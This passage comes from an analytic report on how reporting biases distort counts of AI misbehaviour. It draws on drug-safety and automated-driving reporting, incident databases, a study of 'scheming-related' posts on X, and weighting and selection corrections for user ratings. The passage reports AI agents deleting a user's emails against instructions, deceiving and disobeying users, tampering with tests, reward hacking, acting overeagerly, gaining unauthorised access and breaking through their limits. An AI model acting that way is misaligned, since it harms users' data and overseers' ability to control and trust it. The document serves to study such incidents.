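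Fourteen reports in 30 years is so few that Dew and colleagues must be right about the earlier under-reporting. The regional pattern and the match in symptoms do not rule out genuine reactions either, because a patient might recognise one only after hearing it described on the news. The evidence against a large genuine problem comes from outside the reports. Independent tests found that the new tablets contained the same amount of hormone as the old ones and were bioequivalent, meaning that patients on average absorbed the drug to the same extent. No other country that used the new tablets saw a comparable rise in reports. A minority of patients may still have absorbed them differently, but common complaints such as eye pain and itching are not typical of thyroid trouble. By April 2009 reports had fallen almost to their old level, although about 80% of patients taking thyroxine were still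 on the new tablets that June. The patients who had felt worst may have been among those who switched to another product.

New Zealand had a similar episode when patients had to switch to a generic antidepressant. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie estimated that television stories had a 211% larger effect on reports than print articles did. But the television stories came five months after the print articles, so their audience may already have been worried.

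The evidence that official warnings increase reporting is weaker. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined US reports on 100 drugs about which the FDA had issued an alert. For 43 of the drugs, it also used a sham date five quarters before the real alert, to see how reports changed without one. Reports rose between the two quarters before and the two quarters after for 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. They rose by at least half in 7 cases of each kind.

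This test may understate the effect because the sham dates fell earlier in each drug's life, when its use was probably growing faster. A real alert can also lead doctors to prescribe less, which keeps the number of reports down even if the remaining patients report more readily. Still, the thyroxine case is not enough reason to assume that every warning produces a wave of reports.

Publicity about one product can also increase reports about its competitors. Maciejewski and colleagues, in *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, found that people reported more side effects when a drug was in the news, and that reports rose for other drugs that act in the same way. If AI users behave similarly, a news story about one company's chatbot would raise complaints about competing chatbots too, so using one of them as an unaffected comparison would hide part of the rise. Comparing regions, as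 in New Zealand, is safer when the same version of a model serves both a place that saw the coverage and one that did not.

### Do reports fade as a product ages?

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that British reports on seven anti-inflammatory painkillers rose until the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. If this Weber effect were general, r_c would depend on a product's age, and comparing a new AI model with an old one would require a correction. Weber's own claim was narrower than the established bias that textbooks still cite. He attributed the decline to mild reactions and wrote that doctors went on reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. British guidelines at the time also asked doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, and this rule, which has no equivalent elsewhere, may partly explain the peak.

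Later tests have mostly failed to find the curve. In *The Weber Effect*, Hoffman and colleagues tracked 334,984 US reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for three quarters and then stayed level. A decline after the second year appeared in 6 of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for one. Four of the five authors worked for a firm whose business involves this database, which gave them some interest in finding it reliable. More seriously, they had no figures on how much the drugs were used, and if the number of patients was growing, a level count would mean that reports per patient were falling.

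Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, partly filled that gap. None of their 15 drugs, nearly all cancer treatments, showed the classic curve. For seven of them, they also used the companies' sales revenue and drug prices to estimate reports per thousand units sold. This rate fell in the second year for five of the seven, even though the raw counts rose that year for 13 of the 15 drugs. Reporting may therefore decline somewhat as a drug ages, but without Weber's second-year peak, and the later years followed no common pattern. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a European study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found the peak for only one.

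Even a clear peak in reports soon after launch would not prove that reporting behaviour had changed. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used data on all patients who received the arthritis drug iguratimod, so it did not depend on who chose to report. Side effects were most frequent just after the launch and then declined, and they fell significantly after the company introduced safety measures. Complaints about an AI product may likewise fall after launch because users have lost interest in reporting, users have learned to avoid what the system does badly, or the developer has fixed it. No standard curve describes how complaints change as a product ages, so analysts cannot subtract that effect.

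### Crash reports for automated driving

Several of these causes affect US crash reports for automated driving, which involve AI systems directly. Under a Standing General Order first issued in 2021, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do the driving themselves, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes it as the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

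A manufacturer can report only the crashes it learns about. Some cars send crash data to their maker remotely, through telematics, and this was the most common source in NHTSA's first data release. Customer complaints were the second-largest source for Level 2 cars, Traffic Technology Today reported. Most of these cars are privately owned, and if a car sends no data, its maker may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

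Manufacturers can be slow to learn of even fatal crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted the company a month after the crash. Ford collected data remotely from its cars, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash information.

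In a hypothetical example, two carmakers sell the same number of cars, which are driven the same distance, and each maker's cars have 200 reportable crashes. One maker learns of 90% of its crashes through telematics, and the other learns of 30% from its customers. They file 180 and 60 reports, so the maker with the better data appears three times as dangerous. A duty to report known crashes can even reward a company for not finding out about them. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, wants NHTSA to make clear that a company technically able to detect crashes has a duty to identify and report them.

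NHTSA has warned against ranking manufacturers by these counts. Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA First Report on Autonomous Driving Releases Data, Raises New Questions* explains that the figures are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel, because only the companies have that information. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. These would make it possible to calculate crashes per mile, but the rates would still omit crashes that makers never hear about. In the example, the threefold gap would remain because both fleets drive the same distance.

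The reporting rules also changed when an amendment NHTSA issued on 24 April 2025 took effect on 16 June. Companies now have five days to report severe crashes and report less severe ones monthly, according to a May 2026 NHTSA notice. Less severe crashes involving automated driving systems must be reported only if property damage passes a threshold. Several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they hold different information about it. A crash involving a Level 2 car no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle needed towing. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, it now counts only if someone died or went to hospital, the car struck a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed.

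These changes affect the recording step. If 40% of a maker's earlier Level 2 reports concerned crashes that met only the towing criterion, its count would have dropped by 40% in June 2025 even if its cars drove no differently. A fair comparison across that date has to leave out every crash that only one version of the order covers, and remove duplicates from the earlier period. Comparing robotaxis with Level 2 cars is a similar problem at any date, because the two have different reporting requirements, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns users of the data.

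### Different legal duties

A legal duty to report can raise r_c by forcing companies to pass on what they know, and its definitions determine which events are recorded. The second effect can be seen in Germany, where reports of adverse reactions to ADHD medicines in children and adolescents rose between 2017 and 2018. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes this rise to EU rules that changed companies' duty to forward non-serious cases to the European database. Most of the additional reports came from consumers and concerned non-serious reactions, as one would expect if the rules had changed rather than the medicines.

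AI laws differ even more in what they require companies to report. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A 2023 Chinese regulation requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", a narrow category that includes cases where loss of control over a model leads to death or injury.

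Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty is separate from the commitments on general-purpose AI in the EU's code of practice. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A low number of Article 73 reports in 2026, or none, would therefore be weak evidence of how high-risk systems behave in Europe, and a jump in reports once the duties apply would not mean that the systems' behaviour had become worse.

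Suppose the same chatbot has a million uses in each of the three jurisdictions and misbehaves 1,000 times in each, in the same ways. Of the 1,000 misbehaviours in each jurisdiction, 300 produce content illegal in China, 5 are serious incidents under the EU's code, and none is a critical safety incident under California's rules. The developer has signed the code, learns of every case and complies fully with all three sets of rules.

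| Jurisdiction | Misbehaviours | Official reports |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,000 | 300 |
| European Union | 1,000 | 5 |
| California | 1,000 | 0 |

Companies will not learn of every case. Gailmard and colleagues recommend limiting mandatory reports at first to narrowly defined, severe events and collecting the rest through voluntary reports. That would spare regulators many trivial cases, but the mandatory count would cover only a small part of what goes wrong, and the voluntary count would depend on users' willingness to report. An analyst can compare jurisdictions using only the events that all of them require companies to report. In the example, no such events occurred, so the analyst cannot use mandatory reports to compare the chatbot's behaviour.

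## Reading counts from incident databases and public posts

The law requires companies to report few AI incidents, so most published counts come from news stories and social media posts. What these counts show depends on how each collection finds its cases.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database records alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors review the submissions. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Almost all the reports were media articles in English. Most submitters had sent a single report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors.

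A case therefore has to interest a journalist and then, often, one of a few editors. Richards and colleagues expect news coverage to favour surprising or controversial cases and to miss harms that nobody has yet investigated or clearly described. They also suspect that editors' interests explain some clusters, such as seven incidents involving one gunshot-detection product that police use. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor guide to public attention. One prolific submitter told them about stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

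The database's editors warn against reading its clusters as frequencies. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts by theme the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and 14 of those are among the 25 entries on political influence. Atherton had seen reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. Without that search, the political category might have been less than half the size. The search improved the database as an archive, because the international press had missed many of these cases, but it made comparisons between countries less reliable.

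Dates cause a similar problem. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Counting entries by the month editors added them mostly measures editorial work, while counting them by the date of the event undercounts recent months until the editors catch up. Seven weeks before Atherton's warning, the database's founder, McGregor (2026), had called the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world" while listing its achievements in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. Atherton's account is closer to how the database works.

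What should count as one incident is also unclear. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a Dutch scandal in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. That could count as one incident or as one for every family. Crashes of automated cars often get separate entries, even when the same model fails in much the same way. The editors note that a chatbot with even a small chance of giving a false answer can affect thousands of people, and they have proposed filing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. A count of incidents could then include ten entries for ten car crashes but only one for a chatbot failure that harmed ten thousand users.

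Companies could supply much better data, but McGregor explains that a written record of harm may become evidence against them in a lawsuit. The database was meant to become one of many that companies and governments would share, but after eight years this has not happened. Other projects that use its reports have the same selection bias. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to sort the database's reports into standard categories, so that researchers can follow trends. This makes the entries easier to compare, but it cannot add cases that journalists and editors passed over.

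Official reporting systems can be lopsided too. Most US reports on AI medical devices concern a few products, according to Babic and colleagues (2025). Suppose two devices out of a hundred account for 900 of 1,000 reports. If the maker of one of them starts reporting minor faults it used to leave out, the national total could rise by half without any change in how the devices work.

### The OECD monitor

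The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automates much of this work. Software groups articles from the news service Event Registry that cover the same event, then labels the event an incident if harm occurred or a hazard if it could have. By the end of October 2026 the monitor listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618 in July.

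A broader idea of harm probably explains part of this gap. For instance, according to the OECD entry, the monitor classed job cuts at a bank as an AI incident because the bank had said that AI made some of its work more efficient. The monitor's treatment of large studies lowers its count instead. When British researchers published nearly 700 cases of AI systems disobeying or deceiving users, the monitor filed the whole study as one incident, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026). It found 15 news articles about the study, seven from Greek outlets. The software labelled 14 as describing an incident and one as describing a hazard, because that article mentioned no direct harm.

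The OECD monitor recorded the researchers' later count of more than 300 cases in July as another single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry describes the harms as "direct and significant", but the researchers said that most cases had done no significant harm. About a thousand cases therefore add two incidents to the monitor's total, the same number that two rounds of job cuts would add.

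The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to attract more media attention. This share accounts for growth in news about AI, but not for growth in its use. If 100 of 1,000 AI stories are about incidents one year, and the next year incident stories double while other AI stories triple, the share falls from 10% to about 7%, but this would not show that AI systems had become safer.

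### How the X study found its cases

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, tried to avoid relying on news reports by collecting evidence that users post themselves. For *Scheming in the wild*, its researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI or an AI product, contain a word that described misbehaviour or expressed shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search used over 1,000 keywords, from technical terms such as "sandbagging" to everyday ones such as "problem" and "wtf".

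A search this broad returns mostly irrelevant posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly unrelated ones, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error. A post without a transcript or screenshot was supposed to get 0. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour for which an explanation related to scheming was more plausible than ordinary ones. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer did not intend.

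| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts passing the first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports (score of 5 or more) | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

The study calls the last group "scheming-related", a wider category than scheming. An incident could qualify if the system acted against someone's intentions or concealed something, even if it did not do both. For example, an agent that openly deleted files against instructions could count.

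Several people often post about the same event, so the researchers removed duplicates. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were at least somewhat alike. This left 690 groups. A final review of every group with three or more posts corrected some mistakes, such as six separate cases of Claude deleting data that the software had combined, and brought the total to 698. The researchers call this review manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

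Removing duplicates mattered a great deal. One viral case, in which an agent kept deleting a user's emails after being told to stop, accounted for 112 posts, or an eighth of all credible reports.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by the same rules. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of nine models. Claude also gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task.

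This is decent evidence that the model applies the rules much as an expert would, but it does not show how many of the 895 reports are false. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include clear examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 200 screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the screened posts, it would have produced about 367 false reports, or 41% of the total. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that low. The total also depends heavily on the cutoff score, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5.

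However, these errors would not explain a rise over time. If the model wrongly accepted a constant share of irrelevant posts, false reports would have grown only as fast as the number of posts screened. Removing false reports would make the growth in genuine cases look steeper.

### What the 4.9-fold rise could mean

The study's most widely reported result compares its first 32 days with its last 32.

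| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts passing the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the first row. The other two rows test whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour, or complaining more about AI in general. If so, incidents should have grown roughly in step with those posts, but they rose from 0.21% to 0.60% of the screened posts, a factor of about 2.9. The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily counts, in which incidents grew by about 47% a month, or roughly 27% after allowing for both kinds of posts.

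The comparison does rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that incidents rose only because the whole conversation grew. But the remaining factor of 2.9 can have several causes. If false reports are left aside,

expected incidents = number of uses × p × r

where p is the true rate and r the reporting probability, which here includes posting evidence good enough to score 5. Growth in incidents is the product of the growth in these three quantities. The researchers concede that the systems' propensity to misbehave may have risen, that people may have used agents more, or that users may have posted more good evidence. Each of the following combinations would produce the same factor.

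| What changed, beyond the growth in general talk | Uses | True rate | Reporting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only behaviour | ×1 | ×2.9 | ×1 |
| Only use | ×2.9 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Only reporting | ×1 | ×1 | ×2.9 |
| A little of each | ×1.42 | ×1.42 | ×1.42 |

The last row may be the most realistic, and it needs no dramatic change in anything.

The change in AI systems' behaviour could be larger or smaller than the factor of 2.9. The screened posts include complaints about real misbehaviour that came with weak evidence. If AI systems had started to misbehave twice as often and nothing else had changed, these complaints might have doubled along with the credible incidents, and the comparison would have hidden the whole increase. If users instead learned to attach screenshots and logs to complaints that they would have posted anyway, credible incidents would rise without any change in behaviour.

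Greater use of agents almost certainly explains some of the rise. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software in the viral email case, came out in November 2025, so it can have contributed little or nothing to the first month's count. Several AI companies released new models for coding and other agent work during the same period. An agent that edits files for an hour has more chances to overstep than a chatbot that answers one question. If people moved from chatbots to agents, misbehaviour per use would rise even if each product behaved as before.

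Publicity may also have increased the number of reports. The AI Incident Database dates the email case to 23 February 2026, in the study's last month. Removing duplicates took out repeated posts about that case, but not posts by other users whom it prompted to share their own experiences (stimulated reporting). A simple first check would be to compare the number of posts in the two weeks before 23 February with the number in the two weeks after.

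Better data could separate the three explanations, because they predict different results.

| Data | Behaviour worsened | Use increased | Reporting increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million agent actions | Rise | No change | Rise |
| Misbehaviour by old and new systems on identical tasks | New systems worse | No difference | No difference |
| Incidents per use of a model version that nobody has altered | No change | No change | Rise |
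| Share of the misbehaviours they notice that a fixed group of users post | No change | No change | Rise |

The first row needs usage figures that only the companies have. The second needs tasks that resemble what people actually ask of agents, since a model may behave differently in a test. The third is perhaps the most useful, because an unchanged model cannot develop a new tendency, but it works only if people keep giving the model similar tasks. Companies could also look for misbehaviour directly in a random sample of their own logs.

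Estimating total harm does not require knowing whether incidents increased because agents behaved worse or because people used them more, since a hundred deleted databases do the same damage either way. *Scheming in the wild* suggests that its counts can indicate whether such behaviour is becoming more or less prevalent, which requires only that reporting stayed fairly stable. Agents spread so quickly in those months that the total number of misbehaviours probably did rise. The study offers much weaker evidence that a typical agent became more likely to misbehave on a given task, and it acknowledges that its method cannot reliably track such changes.

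### The counts for summer 2026

CLTR has continued the search as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026 and more than 1,600 since the start of the year, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* puts the July count at 306, up 93.67% from June, which implies 158 that month.

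These figures look less dramatic beside the earlier study, which recorded 319 incidents in its last 32 days, or 10.0 a day, compared with 5.3 a day in June and 9.9 in July. If the observatory still counts in the same way, the rate fell by about half between March and June and then returned to its earlier level. If the doubling in July proved that AI systems became worse, the earlier fall would prove that they had improved greatly in the spring. If the observatory has changed its search or scoring, the July figure may well be a record, but the earlier months need recounting before they can be compared with it.

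The observatory acknowledges that its counts are incomplete. *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (Eastern Eye, 2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases, and that the total is probably too low because it relies on posts on X. *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report on the doubling, adds that the numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to report problems. The undercount would distort the trend if the share of cases the observatory misses changes from month to month, which it may well do.

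Users could have become more likely to report AI misbehaviour in July 2026. In early August, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, wrote in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that several cases of advanced models breaking through their limits and acting on real systems had come to light in the previous few weeks. IST treats these cases as a warning about the models, which they may be. News of the cases could also have led users to watch their own agents more closely and post what they found. Daily counts of reports around the date of each story would help show whether it did.

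The observatory also says that a growing proportion of its cases are severe, judged by the degree of deception or disobedience. This proportion doesn't depend on the total number of posts, but it does depend on which cases people choose to post. Suppose users post 100 mild cases and 20 severe ones in one month. The next month, the agents behave as before, but users have become used to mild disobedience and post only 50 mild cases, along with 20 severe ones. The severe share rises from 17% to 29%.

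News-based and post-based collections can record very different numbers of incidents for the same months. From May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 11 incidents under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, some of which involve criminals using AI as a tool. The observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. Most of the observatory's incidents did little damage, so few journalists would have had a reason to write about them.

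### Reports from developer forums

A third kind of collection draws on places where programmers discuss their tools. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers complaints about AI agents from GitHub, where developers report faults in software, and from the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. The project also collects posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, but its published figures exclude them. A language model sorted the remaining 3,607 reports into categories, which can overlap. The table shows a selection of them.

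| Category | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness (roughly, doing more than the user asked) | 43.4% |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |
| Test tampering | 1.2% |
| Hidden backdoors | 0.4% |

The project is named after reward hacking, which means doing well on a measure of success without doing the task it stands for, but only 6% of its reports describe this behaviour. Reports of overeager agents are seven times as common. This does not show that agents are overeager seven times as often, because developers can notice overeagerness more easily. An overeager agent leaves unrequested file changes, which developers routinely review, while an agent that weakens a test so that it passes leaves a result that looks like success. A hidden backdoor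 can be reported only after someone finds it, so its 0.4% share of reports is weak evidence of how common backdoors are.

The choice of sites also affects the mix of behaviours reported. A person whose companion app flatters them is unlikely to file a bug report on GitHub. The published figures also include only reports with a confidence score of at least 0.9. If that score reflects the language model's confidence in its labels, the cut-off probably favours clear-cut events such as a deleted folder over flattery, which is harder to tell from ordinary politeness.

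Nearly 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm. This fits the observatory's view that most incidents do little damage. But both collections rely heavily on programmers, who often keep backups and can undo an agent's changes, so the agreement is little evidence of how much harm comes to people who follow an AI system's advice on their health or money.

The balance between sites could greatly affect the results, as an invented example shows. Suppose overeagerness makes up half of the reports on GitHub and a tenth of those on the forums. In a collection of 3,000 reports from GitHub and 600 from the forums, its share would be 43%, almost exactly the published figure. With 600 from GitHub and 3,000 from the forums, it would be 17%, even though the agents and their users hadn't changed. The project's code is public, so other researchers could calculate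 the mix for each site separately, but they would still be measuring what that site's users notice and think worth reporting.

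## Correcting user ratings by weighting and selection models

Unlike complaints, ratings include some good outcomes, and the developer has logs of the unrated uses. Post-stratification, inverse-probability weighting and Heckman's selection model use this information in different ways. Each recovers the true rate of misbehaviour if its identifying assumption holds and if users who rate press thumbs-down after a bad answer and thumbs-up after a good one.

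### Post-stratification

Post-stratification corrects for groups of uses that supply too many or too few of the ratings. The analyst sorts all uses, rated or not, into groups such as topics, and finds the share of thumbs-down among each topic's ratings. The analyst then averages these shares, giving each topic the weight it has among all uses:

**estimated true rate = Σ (n_c / N) × (d_c / m_c)**

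Here n_c is the number of uses in topic c, N is the number of uses in all topics, m_c is the number of ratings in the topic and d_c is the number of thumbs-down. Take an invented assistant with 100,000 uses:

| Topic | Uses | Ratings | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-down share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Writing | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Everyday questions | 30,000 | 300 | 60 | 20% |
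| **All** | **100,000** | **1,800** | **510** | **28%** |

The raw figure of 28% is too high because coding, which has the highest rate at 40%, makes up over half of the ratings but only a fifth of the uses. Post-stratification weights each category's rate by its share of uses, which gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 19%.

This is right if, within each topic, users are as likely to rate a bad use as a good one (r_c = f_c), so that ratings are missing at random given the topic. It doesn't matter how much more often coding users rate than others. If the assumption is false, the true odds of a bad use in each topic are the odds among its ratings divided by r_c/f_c. The same 1,800 ratings then fit quite different true rates:

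| Users' readiness to rate bad uses, compared with good ones | True rate |
|---|---|
| Three times as high | 8% |
| Equal | 19% |
| Half as high | 31% |

Finer topics may make the assumption more plausible, but they also leave fewer ratings in each.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting makes each rated use stand in for similar uses that nobody rated. If P_i is the probability that the user rates use i, and Y_i = 1 if that use was bad, then

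**estimated true rate = (1/N) × Σ Y_i / P_i**, summed over the rated uses.

A use with a 5% chance of being rated counts as 20 uses if it is rated, so on average it counts once. In the example, users rate 5% of coding uses and 1% of the others. The thumbs-down therefore represent 400 × 20 + 50 × 100 + 60 × 100 = 19,000 bad uses, which is 19% again. When the probabilities vary only by topic, the two methods always give the same result. Weighting is more flexible when many things affect rating, because a developer can estimate P_i, the probability that a use is rated, from the topic, the length of the conversation and the type of account without needing ratings for every combination.

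*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to film ratings, where people mostly watch and rate what they expect to like. The researchers filled in a complete set of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then revealed about 5% of them, favouring high scores. They tested two sets of predictions. The first mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the second mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The unweighted average error on the revealed ratings was 0.011 stars for the first set and 0.173 for the second, which made the first look more accurate. The true errors were 0.102 and 0.026, and the weighted estimates matched both.

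Weighting worked in this test even though the data were missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a rating depended on the rating itself. But the researchers had set the probabilities. A developer has to estimate them, and for unrated uses it sees the topic but not whether the answer was bad. Estimating P_i from recorded features alone assumes that, among uses with the same features, the quality of the answer doesn't affect whether the user rates it. Post-stratification makes the same assumption, but with fewer features.

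Bayes' rule gives the probability of rating a bad use directly, but it requires the answer in advance:

P(rated | bad) = P(bad | rated) × P(rated) / P(bad)

The last term is the true rate. Schnabel and colleagues could estimate the equivalent term for songs from a small sample in which users had rated randomly chosen songs. They used the overall distribution of ratings only as an input for predicting individual tastes. Someone who wants to know how often an AI system misbehaves could estimate that directly from a random sample of checked uses.

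Wrong probabilities directly distort the estimate. If users rate 6% of bad uses and the developer assumes 2%, each bad use counts three times on average. The method also fails for any group that never rates, such as employees of a company that has switched the button off. Where ratings are very rare, one thumbs-down can stand for thousands of uses, which makes the estimate noisy. Schnabel and colleagues point out that overstating the smallest probabilities may then improve the estimate, if it reduces this noise by more than it adds in bias.

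### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman developed his selection model in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which economists observe only for people who work. People without jobs might have earned less than workers with the same recorded characteristics, and the model allows for such differences. Applied to ratings, it can also allow for unhappy users being more likely to respond than happy users with the same topic and type of account.

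Suppose users can score an answer from 1 to 10. The model has two equations:

- User i gives a score if a_i + u_i > 0.
- The score is s_i = b_i + e_i, whether or not the user reports it.

The terms a_i and b_i are the parts that recorded features predict, while u_i and e_i are everything else. Heckman's model assumes that u_i and e_i jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and may be correlated. If dissatisfied users are keener to rate, the correlation is negative. The average score among users who respond is then

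**b_i + θ × λ(a_i)**

where θ is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of e_i. The function λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the standard normal curve at a_i divided by the area to its left. It is large when few people respond and close to zero when almost everyone does.

The analyst first estimates each use's chance of being rated, using data on both rated and unrated uses, and calculates λ from that chance. The analyst then regresses the reported scores on the recorded features and λ to estimate θ and the corrected scores. If θ is zero, there is no selection under this model beyond what the recorded features explain.

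A selection model works well only with a variable that affects whether users give a rating but not how good the AI's answer was. A developer can create one by showing a pop-up request for a score after a randomly chosen half of uses. Suppose 20% of users respond with the pop-up, giving an average score of 5.3, and 5% respond without it, giving an average of 5.0. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is 1.40 with the pop-up and 2.06 without it, so its coefficient, θ, is −0.3/0.66, or about −0.45. The estimated average for all uses is 5.3 + 0.45 × 1.40, or about 5.9.

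Because the pop-up is shown at random, it is unrelated to the quality of the answers, although it could still affect the scores if it annoys people. The estimate also depends on assuming a normal distribution, because 80% of the users who saw the pop-up still didn't respond. If the average score instead rose linearly with the response rate, it would reach 6.9 if everyone responded.

Variables that a developer already records are usually less suitable. For instance, paying customers may rate more often, but they may also ask harder questions or use a better model. Without a suitable variable, the same features must be used to predict both whether a user responds and what score they give. λ is nearly a linear function of those features over much of its range, so the regression can hardly separate selection from quality, and the result depends on the assumed bell curve. Versions of the model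 for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings have the same weakness.

### A test on simulated ratings

The simulated ratings described earlier come from *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, in which Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan compared several corrections. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from language models that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. They took the 20,000 answers to 5,000 of these prompts and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. They then used software to sort the prompts into 18 topics by meaning and dropped the 49% it could not place, leaving 10,232 answers.

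They then simulated users. Within each topic, satisfied users had a fixed probability of rating, between 2% and 12%. Dissatisfied users were 1 to 10 times as likely to rate, and this factor also varied by topic. Every thumbs-up or thumbs-down matched GPT-4's score. The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%, and the methods estimated it as follows.

| Method | What it assumes about rating habits | Estimate | Error in points |
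|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | Rated answers are typical | 26% | 36.3 |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | Quality has no effect within a topic | 38% | 24.6 |
| Basic model | The same, but topics with few ratings borrow from the rest | 36% | 26.1 |
| Shared rates | Satisfied and dissatisfied users differ, but in the same way in every topic | 85% | 22.2 |
| Shared rates and quality | The same, with one level of quality for all topics | 37% | 25.4 |
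| Topic-specific rates | Habits can differ in every topic | 30% | 32.5 |
| Informed model | The same, with outside facts about typical habits | 55% | 7.7 |

The last five methods are Bayesian models, which start with a prior (a spread of plausible values for each unknown) and adjust it to the data. In the informed model, the priors were that satisfied users rate roughly 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. Both of these priors allowed considerable variation, and the prior on quality was no more specific than in the basic model. The other four models had only weak priors and missed by 22 to 33 points.

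The paper's basic approach assumes that, within a topic, quality does not affect whether users respond, so ratings are missing at random given the topic. The simulation deliberately violated this assumption. The last four models in the table drop it, but of these only the informed model came close to the truth.

Morandi and Viswanathan also varied the largest factor by which dissatisfied users could be more likely to respond.

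| Largest factor | Raw mean, error in points | Weighting by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection on quality) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

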